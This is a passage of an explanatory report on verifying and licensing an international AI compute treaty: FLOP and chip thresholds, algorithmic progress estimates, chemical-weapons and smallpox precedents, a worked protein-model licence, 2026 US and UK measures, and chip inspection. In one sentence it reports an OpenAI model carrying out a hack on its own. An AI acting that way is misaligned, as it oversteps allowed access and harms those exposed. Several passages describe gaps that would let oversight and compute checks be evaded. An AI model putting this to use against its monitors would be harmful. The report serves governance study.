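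The AI researcher David Dalrymple sketched a similar pair of thresholds in 2023. Inspectors would have to watch any run above the lower threshold as it happened. Runs above the higher one would be banned unless a supermajority of an expert board found their safety measures convincing and every party to the rules agreed. Dalrymple did not limit this exception to narrow applications, so it is closer to a licence for a supervised project than MIRI's exceptions are.

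Both of Dalrymple's thresholds would rise slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in ability at the end of a pause, and an international board could quickly lower them after a discovery that made training more efficient. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change needs the approval of the Executive Council, where the United States or China could veto a lower limit.

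The total also depends on how a treaty counts operations. Developers can train with 8-bit numbers, which are coarser than 16-bit ones but let an H100 do twice as many operations per second. Scher and colleagues count every operation in the format used, or convert the total to 16-bit operations if that gives a higher figure, so developers can't lower the total by choosing a coarser format. Dalrymple would weight operations by format, from 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication to 1.33 for a 64-bit one. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, which, read literally, would let a developer who trains entirely in 8-bit arithmetic report a total of zero.

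### What sixteen chips can do

Sixteen H100s at half their theoretical speed perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate they reach:

- 10^22 FLOP in about 14 days
- 10^24 FLOP in about 4 years
- 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs when MIRI published its draft, in about 2,000 years

With 8-bit arithmetic these times halve, which is how MIRI arrives at its own figures of one week and two years.

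One reader of the draft concluded from the last figure that the limit was much too low. The reader argued that runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP had caused no catastrophe, so it would be enough if an unmonitored cluster needed about 50 years to match them. That standard would allow 64 chips even if methods improved tenfold. Another reader added that 16 chips do not have enough memory to train a frontier model.

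MIRI answers that the relevant threshold is 10^24 FLOP, where its ban begins. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 64 chips would reach that threshold in six months. The objection also leaves too little room for better methods, since a tenfold margin lasts only about two years if methods improve threefold each year.

The sixteen-chip limit does much less to enforce the lower threshold. The owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP within one or two weeks and 10^23 within two to five months. Both runs would be illegal without approval, but no inspector would be present to detect them.

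MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot keep reliable track of clusters as small as sixteen H100s, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only computations that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. A limit of thousands of chips per cluster would be far easier to enforce, but 2,000 H100s running at half their peak speed reach 10^24 FLOP in twelve days, so it would make sense only in a regime that also allowed much larger training runs.

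### How better methods erode the limits

MIRI assumes that the FLOP needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a rate taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^24 / 3^t after t years. That falls to 10^22 when 3^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. Anyone could then train, without permission, a model that is prohibited today.

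The machine limit would have to shrink equally fast to give the same protection, from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI, so the limit would fall to the capacity of a single PC in the fourth or fifth year.

Estimates differ widely on how fast the computation needed for a given capability is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). It also cites a 3.22-fold reduction per year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), derived from the falling price of running open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold per year.

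Studies of recent models tend to give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less computation. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but there were few data points and the researchers call the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a trend to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimated a yearly reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold, including gains from post-training. A reader objected that developers are more likely to have tuned the later models to the benchmarks, and the author accepted this as an important limitation.

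Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, which is less than a doubling each year.

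| Estimate | Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Time for 10^24 to become 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.9 times | 7.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.7 times | 4.7 years |
| Rounded figure used by MIRI | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 times | 2 years |
| MIRI, recent models | 16 to 60 times | 13 to 20 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the runs, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that methods for runs of 10^16 FLOP may have improved only 20-fold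 in a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better algorithms may therefore weaken low thresholds more slowly than high ones, which is a point in favour of MIRI's low thresholds. It is unclear how much more slowly, because even 10^22 FLOP is a million times larger than the 10^16 FLOP runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

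Progress has also accelerated in 2026. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these results for the independent evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the logarithmic measure OpenAI used had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months.

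The sevenfold figure does not measure how fast a threshold erodes, because loss falls when developers use more FLOP as well as when they use it more efficiently. Another METR estimate is more worrying for the drafters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold and the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1.

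### Limiting the loss or restricting the research

A regime could avoid this erosion by limiting loss instead of FLOP, since a more efficient run would hit the limit sooner. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a common yardstick for safety standards that each AI company would commit to on its own. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

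Loss is an incomplete measure because it covers only pre-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A treaty based on loss would therefore still need a separate limit on post-training, presumably in FLOP.

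Scher and colleagues would try to stop training methods from improving at all. Their research restrictions cover more efficient training, training across scattered machines, the design of more efficient AI chips, and ways to manufacture those chips. The technical body would decide which of this work states must monitor and which they must ban. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the work. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an inspector who found a new one would have evidence of illegal research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

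One concern is that the computation needed for AI falls threefold each year, which would eventually force inspectors to monitor home computers. Another is that it could fall suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Governments would have time to lower their limits during a steady decline, but a jump might come without warning. And if researchers found a different approach to AI that needed few chips, neither kind of limit would help much.

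Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". One objection they discuss is that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that a superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. Another objection is legal. They model the restrictions on a 1946 American law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped a case against a publication that wanted to describe the hydrogen bomb.

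Enforcing a research ban would also be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with, but they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might escape notice. MIRI adds that a ban would be harder to verify if AI models that can do AI research became widespread. METR estimates that AI already accounts for most of the current acceleration, which suggests that verification is already harder for this reason. Patel and Han's experiment points to another difficulty. If most progress comes from better data, the ban would have to cover people who select and clean text, and their work is harder to distinguish from ordinary data processing than inventing a new algorithm is.

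The restrictions are nevertheless hard to remove from the plan. Without them, governments would have to keep lowering the limits, whereas they raised the MTOPS limits over time. Supervised projects add to the problem, because if a licensed project develops better training methods, everyone else's small machines become more dangerous as soon as those methods leak.

### Cases at the boundary

**Weather and physics.** Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters by a search or learning method, so a weather simulation that solves known equations doesn't count as one. Their limit on machines still covers a forecaster's supercomputer, because they found no clear line between AI chips and other chips. The technical body could separate forecasting from AI training by restricting the precision of a machine's arithmetic. Simulations often need 64-bit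 numbers, while AI training can use 16 or 8 bits, so a machine that was fast only in 64-bit arithmetic would be much more useful to a forecaster than to an AI developer. Some newer forecasting programs learn from past weather instead of solving equations, and training one would count towards the FLOP limits.

The technical body may grant exceptions above 10^24 FLOP, and it may also presume approval for a narrow medical model between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The test is whether the work advances general abilities, which is a matter of judgement and can't be determined from a FLOP count. The limits also do little to prevent misuse. A small biology model could help someone make a weapon without being a step towards superintelligence, and Dalrymple warned that his thresholds should not distract from such risks.

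**Fine-tuning.** Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but they would cap further training at 10^23 FLOP. Their articles on training set no rule for adding up successive runs, so a developer might try to improve an old model in several permitted steps. Dalrymple's scheme closes this gap by counting all the computation in a model's ancestry since September 2021. A fine-tuned copy therefore starts with the original's full total, and even a small change to a frontier model could need permission.

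Running a trained model, known as inference, does not change its parameters, so an operator could spend 10^25 FLOP on answers from an old model without starting a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that extra computation during inference can also improve a finished model's performance. Reinforcement learning combines inference with training, since a model produces many attempts at a task and a program then adjusts its parameters according to the results. A treaty has to specify whether the attempts count, or a developer could report only the adjustments and leave out much of the computation. The same question arises when a large model writes the training data for a small one. Dalrymple would count the large model's computation too.

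**Training spread over many sites.** Scher and colleagues treat chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the owner networks them to work on the same task. The last condition would cover small sites that trained one model together over the internet. But one site with sixteen H100s at half speed performs about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so only four sites could break the ban by reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year, if slow connections did not reduce their output. Their chips would be worth about $2 million at 2025 prices. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 2,000 sites and $1 billion worth of chips.

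## How a project and its site would be licensed

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers would need permission for medium-sized training runs and for any exception to the ban. This kind of licensing would be new to computing, but governments have long restricted some dangerous research to approved sites. They also let international inspectors into the sites that work with the most toxic chemicals or smallpox virus.

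### One small factory for nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids chemical weapons but lets each member state make small amounts of even the deadliest agents. Sarin, VX and sulphur mustard are on its Schedule 1 list, and its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the rules for making them. A state may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, or for protective work such as testing gas masks. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

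Most production has to take place at a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. A state could start ignoring the convention's one-tonne limit overnight, but it would have only small vessels until it built a bigger plant. A limit on the number of chips at a site would slow a violator in the same way.

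The annex also allows smaller amounts elsewhere:

| Site | Purposes | Limit | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | 1 tonne for the whole state | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Further approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

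At least 180 days before a new small-scale facility opens, the state must send the facility's exact location, an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. The state must give the same notice of planned changes. Within 90 days after the end of each year, it declares what the facility made, by what method and from which ingredients, how much it used and for what, and how much it stored or shipped. It must also declare each year's planned production at least 90 days before the year begins.

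Inspectors first check the site's description, including the size of the vessels. They then return as often as the risk justifies and monitor the site with instruments installed there. At the small-scale facility, they mainly check that the declared quantities are correct and stay within one tonne. At the other declared facilities, they also check that nobody makes an undeclared chemical or diverts a declared one, and that the amounts fit the stated need.

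The state approves its own facility, so this is not an international licence. The OPCW cannot refuse a facility on the grounds that the research is pointless. But it has some influence, because a new facility may not open until the state and the OPCW have signed an agreement on how inspections will work there.

Much of this would suit computing. Just as inspectors can weigh a chemical, they can count FLOP without judging whether the work is worthwhile. The annex also says that a state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, with 30 days' notice, and that the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. A computing licence would need a similar rule for model weights, although weights are far harder to keep in one place because they can be copied without moving the original.

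The 180-day notice period would fit less well. If training methods improve threefold each year, a run of a given size would achieve about 1.7 times as much after 180 days (3^(180/365) ≈ 1.7). Approving a run on the day of the application would therefore mean approving a stronger model than the one described in the application.

### The two smallpox laboratories

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and asked laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus or hand them over. Since 1984 only two sites have officially held live virus. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other was an institute in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved its collection to Vector, a virology centre near Novosibirsk.

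Scientists at either site who want to work with live virus must send WHO a proposal. An expert advisory committee, which WHO set up in 1999, reviews whether the work is essential for public health and needs live virus. The permitted aims are mostly better diagnostic tests, vaccines and antiviral drugs. In 2002 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, required all such research to be aimed at a definite outcome, limited in time and periodically reviewed. WHO also sends a team to inspect safety at each site roughly every two years. Other laboratories may hold pieces of the virus's DNA, but no more than a fifth of the genome.

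This procedure is closer to a licence than the chemical one, because outsiders judge each experiment on its merits, but it has also caused more argument. In 2004 the advisory committee backed a plan to insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to speed up drug testing. Critics objected to any genetic modification of smallpox, and the dispute reached the Assembly the following year. In 2007 the Assembly asked WHO to review the committee's membership, include more public health experts and people from developing countries, and ensure that members had no conflicts of interest. A committee on large AI models would have the same problem with conflicts of interest, since many of the people qualified to judge a training run work for the companies that want to carry one out.

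The longest dispute is over whether the virus should still exist. In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying both collections by June 1999. It postponed this to no later than 2002, then allowed the laboratories to keep the virus with no fixed end date. The United States and Russia argued that they needed live virus to develop drugs and vaccines in case somebody attacked with a hidden stock. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, wanted the virus destroyed. The United States approved a drug for smallpox in 2018 and another in 2021, but the research continued. A permission that everyone described as temporary has lasted more than 25 years, partly because the two states holding the virus wanted to keep it. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, and WHO cannot close a laboratory in either country.

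The approved sites also did not hold all the virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union had stockpiled tonnes of smallpox virus. He also described weapons work on smallpox at Vector in the late 1980s, when the Moscow institute was still the only approved Soviet site. In 2014 workers found six forgotten vials in a storage room on a government research campus in Maryland, and two contained live virus.

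Chemistry has since made it easier to bypass the two sites. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta described assembling horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered from a company, for about $100,000. Someone could probably make smallpox the same way. Better training methods would similarly weaken a computing regime.

### Who licenses maximum-containment laboratories

Both smallpox sites are maximum-containment laboratories (biosafety level 4, or BSL-4), where staff handle the most dangerous germs in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The *Global BioLabs Report* (2023) counted 51 of these laboratories in operation.

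No international body licenses laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In the United States, two federal departments register laboratories that hold certain listed germs and toxins, and other countries have their own rules. WHO publishes a safety manual, but it is only advisory. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Member states have agreed to report their maximum-containment laboratories every year, but many don't, and nobody inspects the laboratories that are reported. The exception is for smallpox virus, where WHO inspects the two laboratories that hold it, in Atlanta and Novosibirsk, every two years.

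Smallpox has limits as a model for AI. WHO could confine the virus to two sites because it had disappeared everywhere else and had almost no commercial use. Large AI computers are more like ordinary BSL-4 laboratories, because many countries already have them, want more and regulate them at home.

### The application

A computing regime has to limit both machines and training runs, so it would probably license the site and each large computation separately. The chemical convention mainly regulates the facility, whereas WHO approves experiments one by one. A data centre operates for years and may carry out hundreds of training runs, so re-examining its walls and guards for each one would be wasteful.

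The developer would apply for a licence for the run, and the data centre's owner would apply for one for the site. Both would almost certainly apply to their own government first, because companies are not parties to treaties and the host state has to answer for what happens on its territory. The old supercomputer safeguards often worked this way, with the buyer's government certifying the buyer's promises.

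*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system could grow out of existing national rules. At first, companies would only have to notify their government before a very large training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, such as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write safety cases. In the last stage, a regulator would have to approve the run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some hazardous biological experiments. It would refuse if it was not satisfied that the risk was low enough.

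Belfield's risk assessment would cover the model's expected abilities, information security and plans for testing. An application to an international body would need more detail, because its reviewers would know less about the company and trust it less. It would have to state:

- The purpose of the model, who will use it and whether anyone else will receive the weights.
- All the training data, with a digital fingerprint of the files so that a later substitution would show.
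- The number of weights, the amount of data, the number format and the expected total of FLOP.
- The site, the particular chips and the dates.
- The protection of the weights and the training program against theft.

Reviewers can check the figures for size against each other. For most language models and similar designs, the total computation is about six FLOP per weight for each item of data, such as a piece of a word. Roughly two are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Reviewers can also estimate the total from the chips and dates, and a large difference between the two estimates would need explaining.

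The application should cover security because a licence achieves little if somebody copies the model when the run ends. Belfield uses a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. No company had reached SL3 when Belfield wrote. Belfield suggests that companies aiming for SL4 or SL5 may need help from their country's intelligence agencies, which would be awkward to disclose to an international body with Chinese and American staff.

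### The decision

The proposals differ most on who should make the final decision. Belfield would leave each decision to a national regulator, while an International AI Agency would set common safeguards and check that national systems followed them. States without a certified system could not import advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) outlines a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause development. Scher and colleagues would give the decision to an international technical body that the United States and China would control jointly.

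National decisions are quicker and less intrusive, but the regulator and the applicant may want the same thing. A government that believes it is in a race will find it hard to refuse its leading company. With joint decisions, either government could block the other's projects for commercial or military reasons while claiming to be cautious. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right about restraint overall, each government would still have a reason to delay any rival project it envied.

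The default outcome when nobody decides on an application could matter a great deal. Under the earlier version of MIRI's draft, a run in the middle range is approved after 30 days without a response, unless the technical body gives notice that it needs longer. This keeps a slow or understaffed office from holding up harmless research. For a run above the prohibited level, refusal is the safer default, because otherwise the most dangerous projects would be approved whenever the council deadlocked or failed to meet.

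The licensing workload would depend on the threshold. Belfield sets the level for extra scrutiny at 10^26 FLOP and expects it to rise over time, so that it covers only a few companies, each doing one or two such runs a year. MIRI's requirement for permission starts ten thousand times lower and would also cover universities and small firms. Belfield's argument that compliance would cost little compared with the project is convincing for a billion-dollar run but not for a $50,000 one.

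### Conditions, tests and renewal

An approved developer would receive a licence specifying the permitted chips, program, data and people, and an end date, much as the supercomputer safeguard plans do. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that others can verify, report on and audit. This is plausible for a condition such as "no more than 1,000 chips for 30 days", but much less so for "no improvement in general abilities", which depends on what the reviewers choose to test. A sensible licence would rely on conditions like the chip limit wherever possible.

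While the project runs, Belfield proposes that the largest data centres send auditors detailed but anonymous usage reports. These would show whether the chips were in use without disclosing what they computed, and would mainly help auditors find undeclared training runs. Regulators might eventually visit the data centres to check the reports and look for tampering with the chips. Anyone who started a run without giving notice would have to stop it and might face penalties.

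A licensed project needs checks during training, because a model can acquire dangerous abilities partway through. MIRI's earlier draft would let inspectors ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run, and order a pause if their tests showed something worrying. Developers have started to accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says these documents should ideally be full safety cases, but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

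A licence could follow this pattern by covering only one stage at a time. The developer would stop at an agreed point, hand over the test results, and need a new signature to continue. Idle chips bring in no revenue, so the developer would press for a quick decision, and the supervising body would need staff ready to test the model the day work paused.

The finished model would need its own permission. In Belfield's last stage, regulators decide whether a company may release a high-risk model, and can first demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for closing off the path to superintelligence, proposes hardware that would run a model only for a limited time or amount of computation before requiring a new licence signal. Withholding the signal would turn the model off. The essay also describes "attested training", which produces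 a cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power used to train a model. A site could then refuse to run any model without such a proof. Neither technique would stop somebody from running a copy of the weights on chips that lack these controls.

The site's licence could run for a year at a time, with declarations before and after each year, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The smallpox case suggests that the licence should lapse unless somebody actively renews it. When the World Health Assembly disagreed about destroying the remaining virus, the United States and Russia kept it by default, so the members who wanted it destroyed had to persuade the others. If disagreement had automatically led to destruction, the United States and Russia would have had to persuade the other members every few years to let them keep it.

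### A protein model of 5 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a research institute in South Korea wants to train a model on the sequences of known proteins to help design enzymes and drugs. The model will have 70 billion weights. The data consist of 400 billion amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the program will go through them three times, which makes 1.2 × 10^12 items. Training will therefore require 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^12), or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The institute plans to use 256 H100s. At half their theoretical speed, they would together perform 1.28 × 10^17 FLOP per second and finish in about 45 days, so the two estimates agree.

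The Korean model is a realistic size. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, used slightly more than 10^24 FLOP for its protein model ESM3 in 2024. Under MIRI's draft, ESM3 would have needed a special exception, while the Korean model would need only ordinary approval. MIRI's estimates put the cost of training the Korean model at about $500,000. The run's 256 chips exceed the limit for an undeclared site, so the institute would also have to rent time at a declared data centre or have its own building approved.

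To benefit from MIRI's presumption of approval for medical models, the institute would have to show that its model is narrow. Its best evidence would be the training data, because a model trained only on protein sequences cannot hold a conversation or write software. Reviewers would check that the data files contained no ordinary text or computer code, and that the training program used no forbidden methods that might help someone build a general model. They could probably clear the project of superintelligence concerns within the 30 days.

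Biological weapons are a harder question because a model that can design a useful enzyme may also help to design a toxin. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general models above 10^26 FLOP, but the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Korean model is at five times that lower threshold. A supervising body that looked only for signs of superintelligence would license it without checking whether it could help to design toxins. To check for that, the body would need biologists on its staff as well as computer scientists.

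It could deal with part of the problem by requiring the institute to leave out proteins from viruses that infect people. EvolutionaryScale removed viral and toxin data from the training set of the ESM3 version that it released openly. The other conditions might be:

- The run uses only the 256 listed chips and ends after 50 days. Without an end date, the same machines would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP on about the ninetieth day.
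- The institute pauses on days 15 and 30 and gives inspectors a checkpoint to test.
- It does not pass on the weights without permission. Someone could put back much of the missing knowledge about viruses with far less than 10^22 FLOP of further training, which needs no approval.

The precedents would lead to different answers. An office modelled on the chemical convention would accept the project if the quantities were correct and the purpose was on the list, but the institute would have to wait 180 days before starting a 45-day run at a new site. WHO's committee would ask whether the research was essential and whether a smaller model would do, and might well refuse. MIRI's presumption in favour of medical work is more generous than either. That seems right, because the project's main danger is not the one the treaty addresses.

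### What the laws of late 2026 would supply

Today the institute could probably train its model without anyone's permission. The main American proposals and rules cover much larger models and mostly concern their release, but a few contain provisions that a licence could use.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Part of a licence |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Approval before release, with independent testers |
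| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testers inside companies, safety standards, limits on growth, emergency halts |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent testers and power to block a model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| California's SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Disclosure by the developer |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November | Permission for hardware, depending on who uses it |
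| Manchester Compact | British proposal | Shared principles between states |

The United States already has a kind of licensing system. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up supposedly voluntary tests for frontier models. Within weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the tests had in effect become compulsory. The government had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the government had still not published the framework behind this system, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, an international supervising body could not test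 an American checkpoint.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn this practice into law. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had earlier called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so reviewers would find an application harder to judge.

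The SAFE AI Act comes closest to supervising a project while it is under way. Its sponsors announced an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a discussion draft by early December. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies' own staff used them. According to Hashim and colleagues, a federal AI standards centre could also require companies to keep to limits on how fast a model's abilities grow or on the "inputs" to its development. Computing power is such an input, so the centre could presumably cap the amount used in a training run. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

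Two other proposals deal mainly with what happens when something goes wrong. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that in July, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care for developers. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

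The six signatories of the White House accord of September are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. The accord commits them to internal controls and independent audits, but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as no more than "morally" binding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors who already know a company's systems would be useful to a supervising body. But the companies will choose and pay these auditors, and there is no licence that could be withdrawn if an auditor finds a problem.

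California's law, SB 53, is about as useful a precedent for the declaration as the accord is for audits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets developers design their own methods of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods, and empowers government bodies to check their claims. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, 200 times the compute used to train the protein model, and does not require anyone's consent before training.

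Only the chip rule requires a permit for hardware. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes a gap like the one visiting Soviet-bloc scientists used in the 1980s. A supervising body could adopt the practice of asking data centres who their customers are, but it could hardly adopt the rule itself, because the rule depends on the customer's nationality rather than the computation and China has good reason to see it as directed against Chinese interests.

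Britain's proposal is the only one on the list meant for many governments at once. In November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Agreed disclosure rules could become the basis of a common application form, and agreed rules on independent checks could let one country accept another's test results. Neither the announcement nor any of the American measures proposes an international body that could refuse an application.

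## How inspectors would check a running machine

Suppose the South Korean institute gets its licence and its 256 H100s start training the protein model. The licence allows one run of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, on those chips, within 50 days. Inspectors must check whether the institute keeps to these terms. Inspecting the racks by eye will not help much, because a chip looks the same whatever it computes.

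Baker and colleagues identify four claims an inspector has to confirm: that the declared computation took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared machines ran nothing else, and that the host has no other large machines hidden elsewhere. A violator will target whichever claim inspectors check least well, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Inspectors search for hidden machines mostly away from the licensed site, but the other three claims can be followed through a single inspection.

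### Counting the chips

The operator registers the serial number and position of every chip. Inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the register, seal the racks and install cameras that show whether anyone adds, removes or rewires a chip. If they visit during construction, they can also look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

None of this needs new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI survey that preceded the institute's draft treaty, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that governments could have registers and chip counts working in under a year. Joint monitoring of everything that passes through a site's gates, for which the START nuclear treaty is a precedent, would take under two years.

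Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a signal and time the reply, since a fast reply can't come from far away. But the chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is two to four years away. It would be more useful for scattered small sites than for a supervised project, where inspectors are present anyway.

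### Whether the declared run took place

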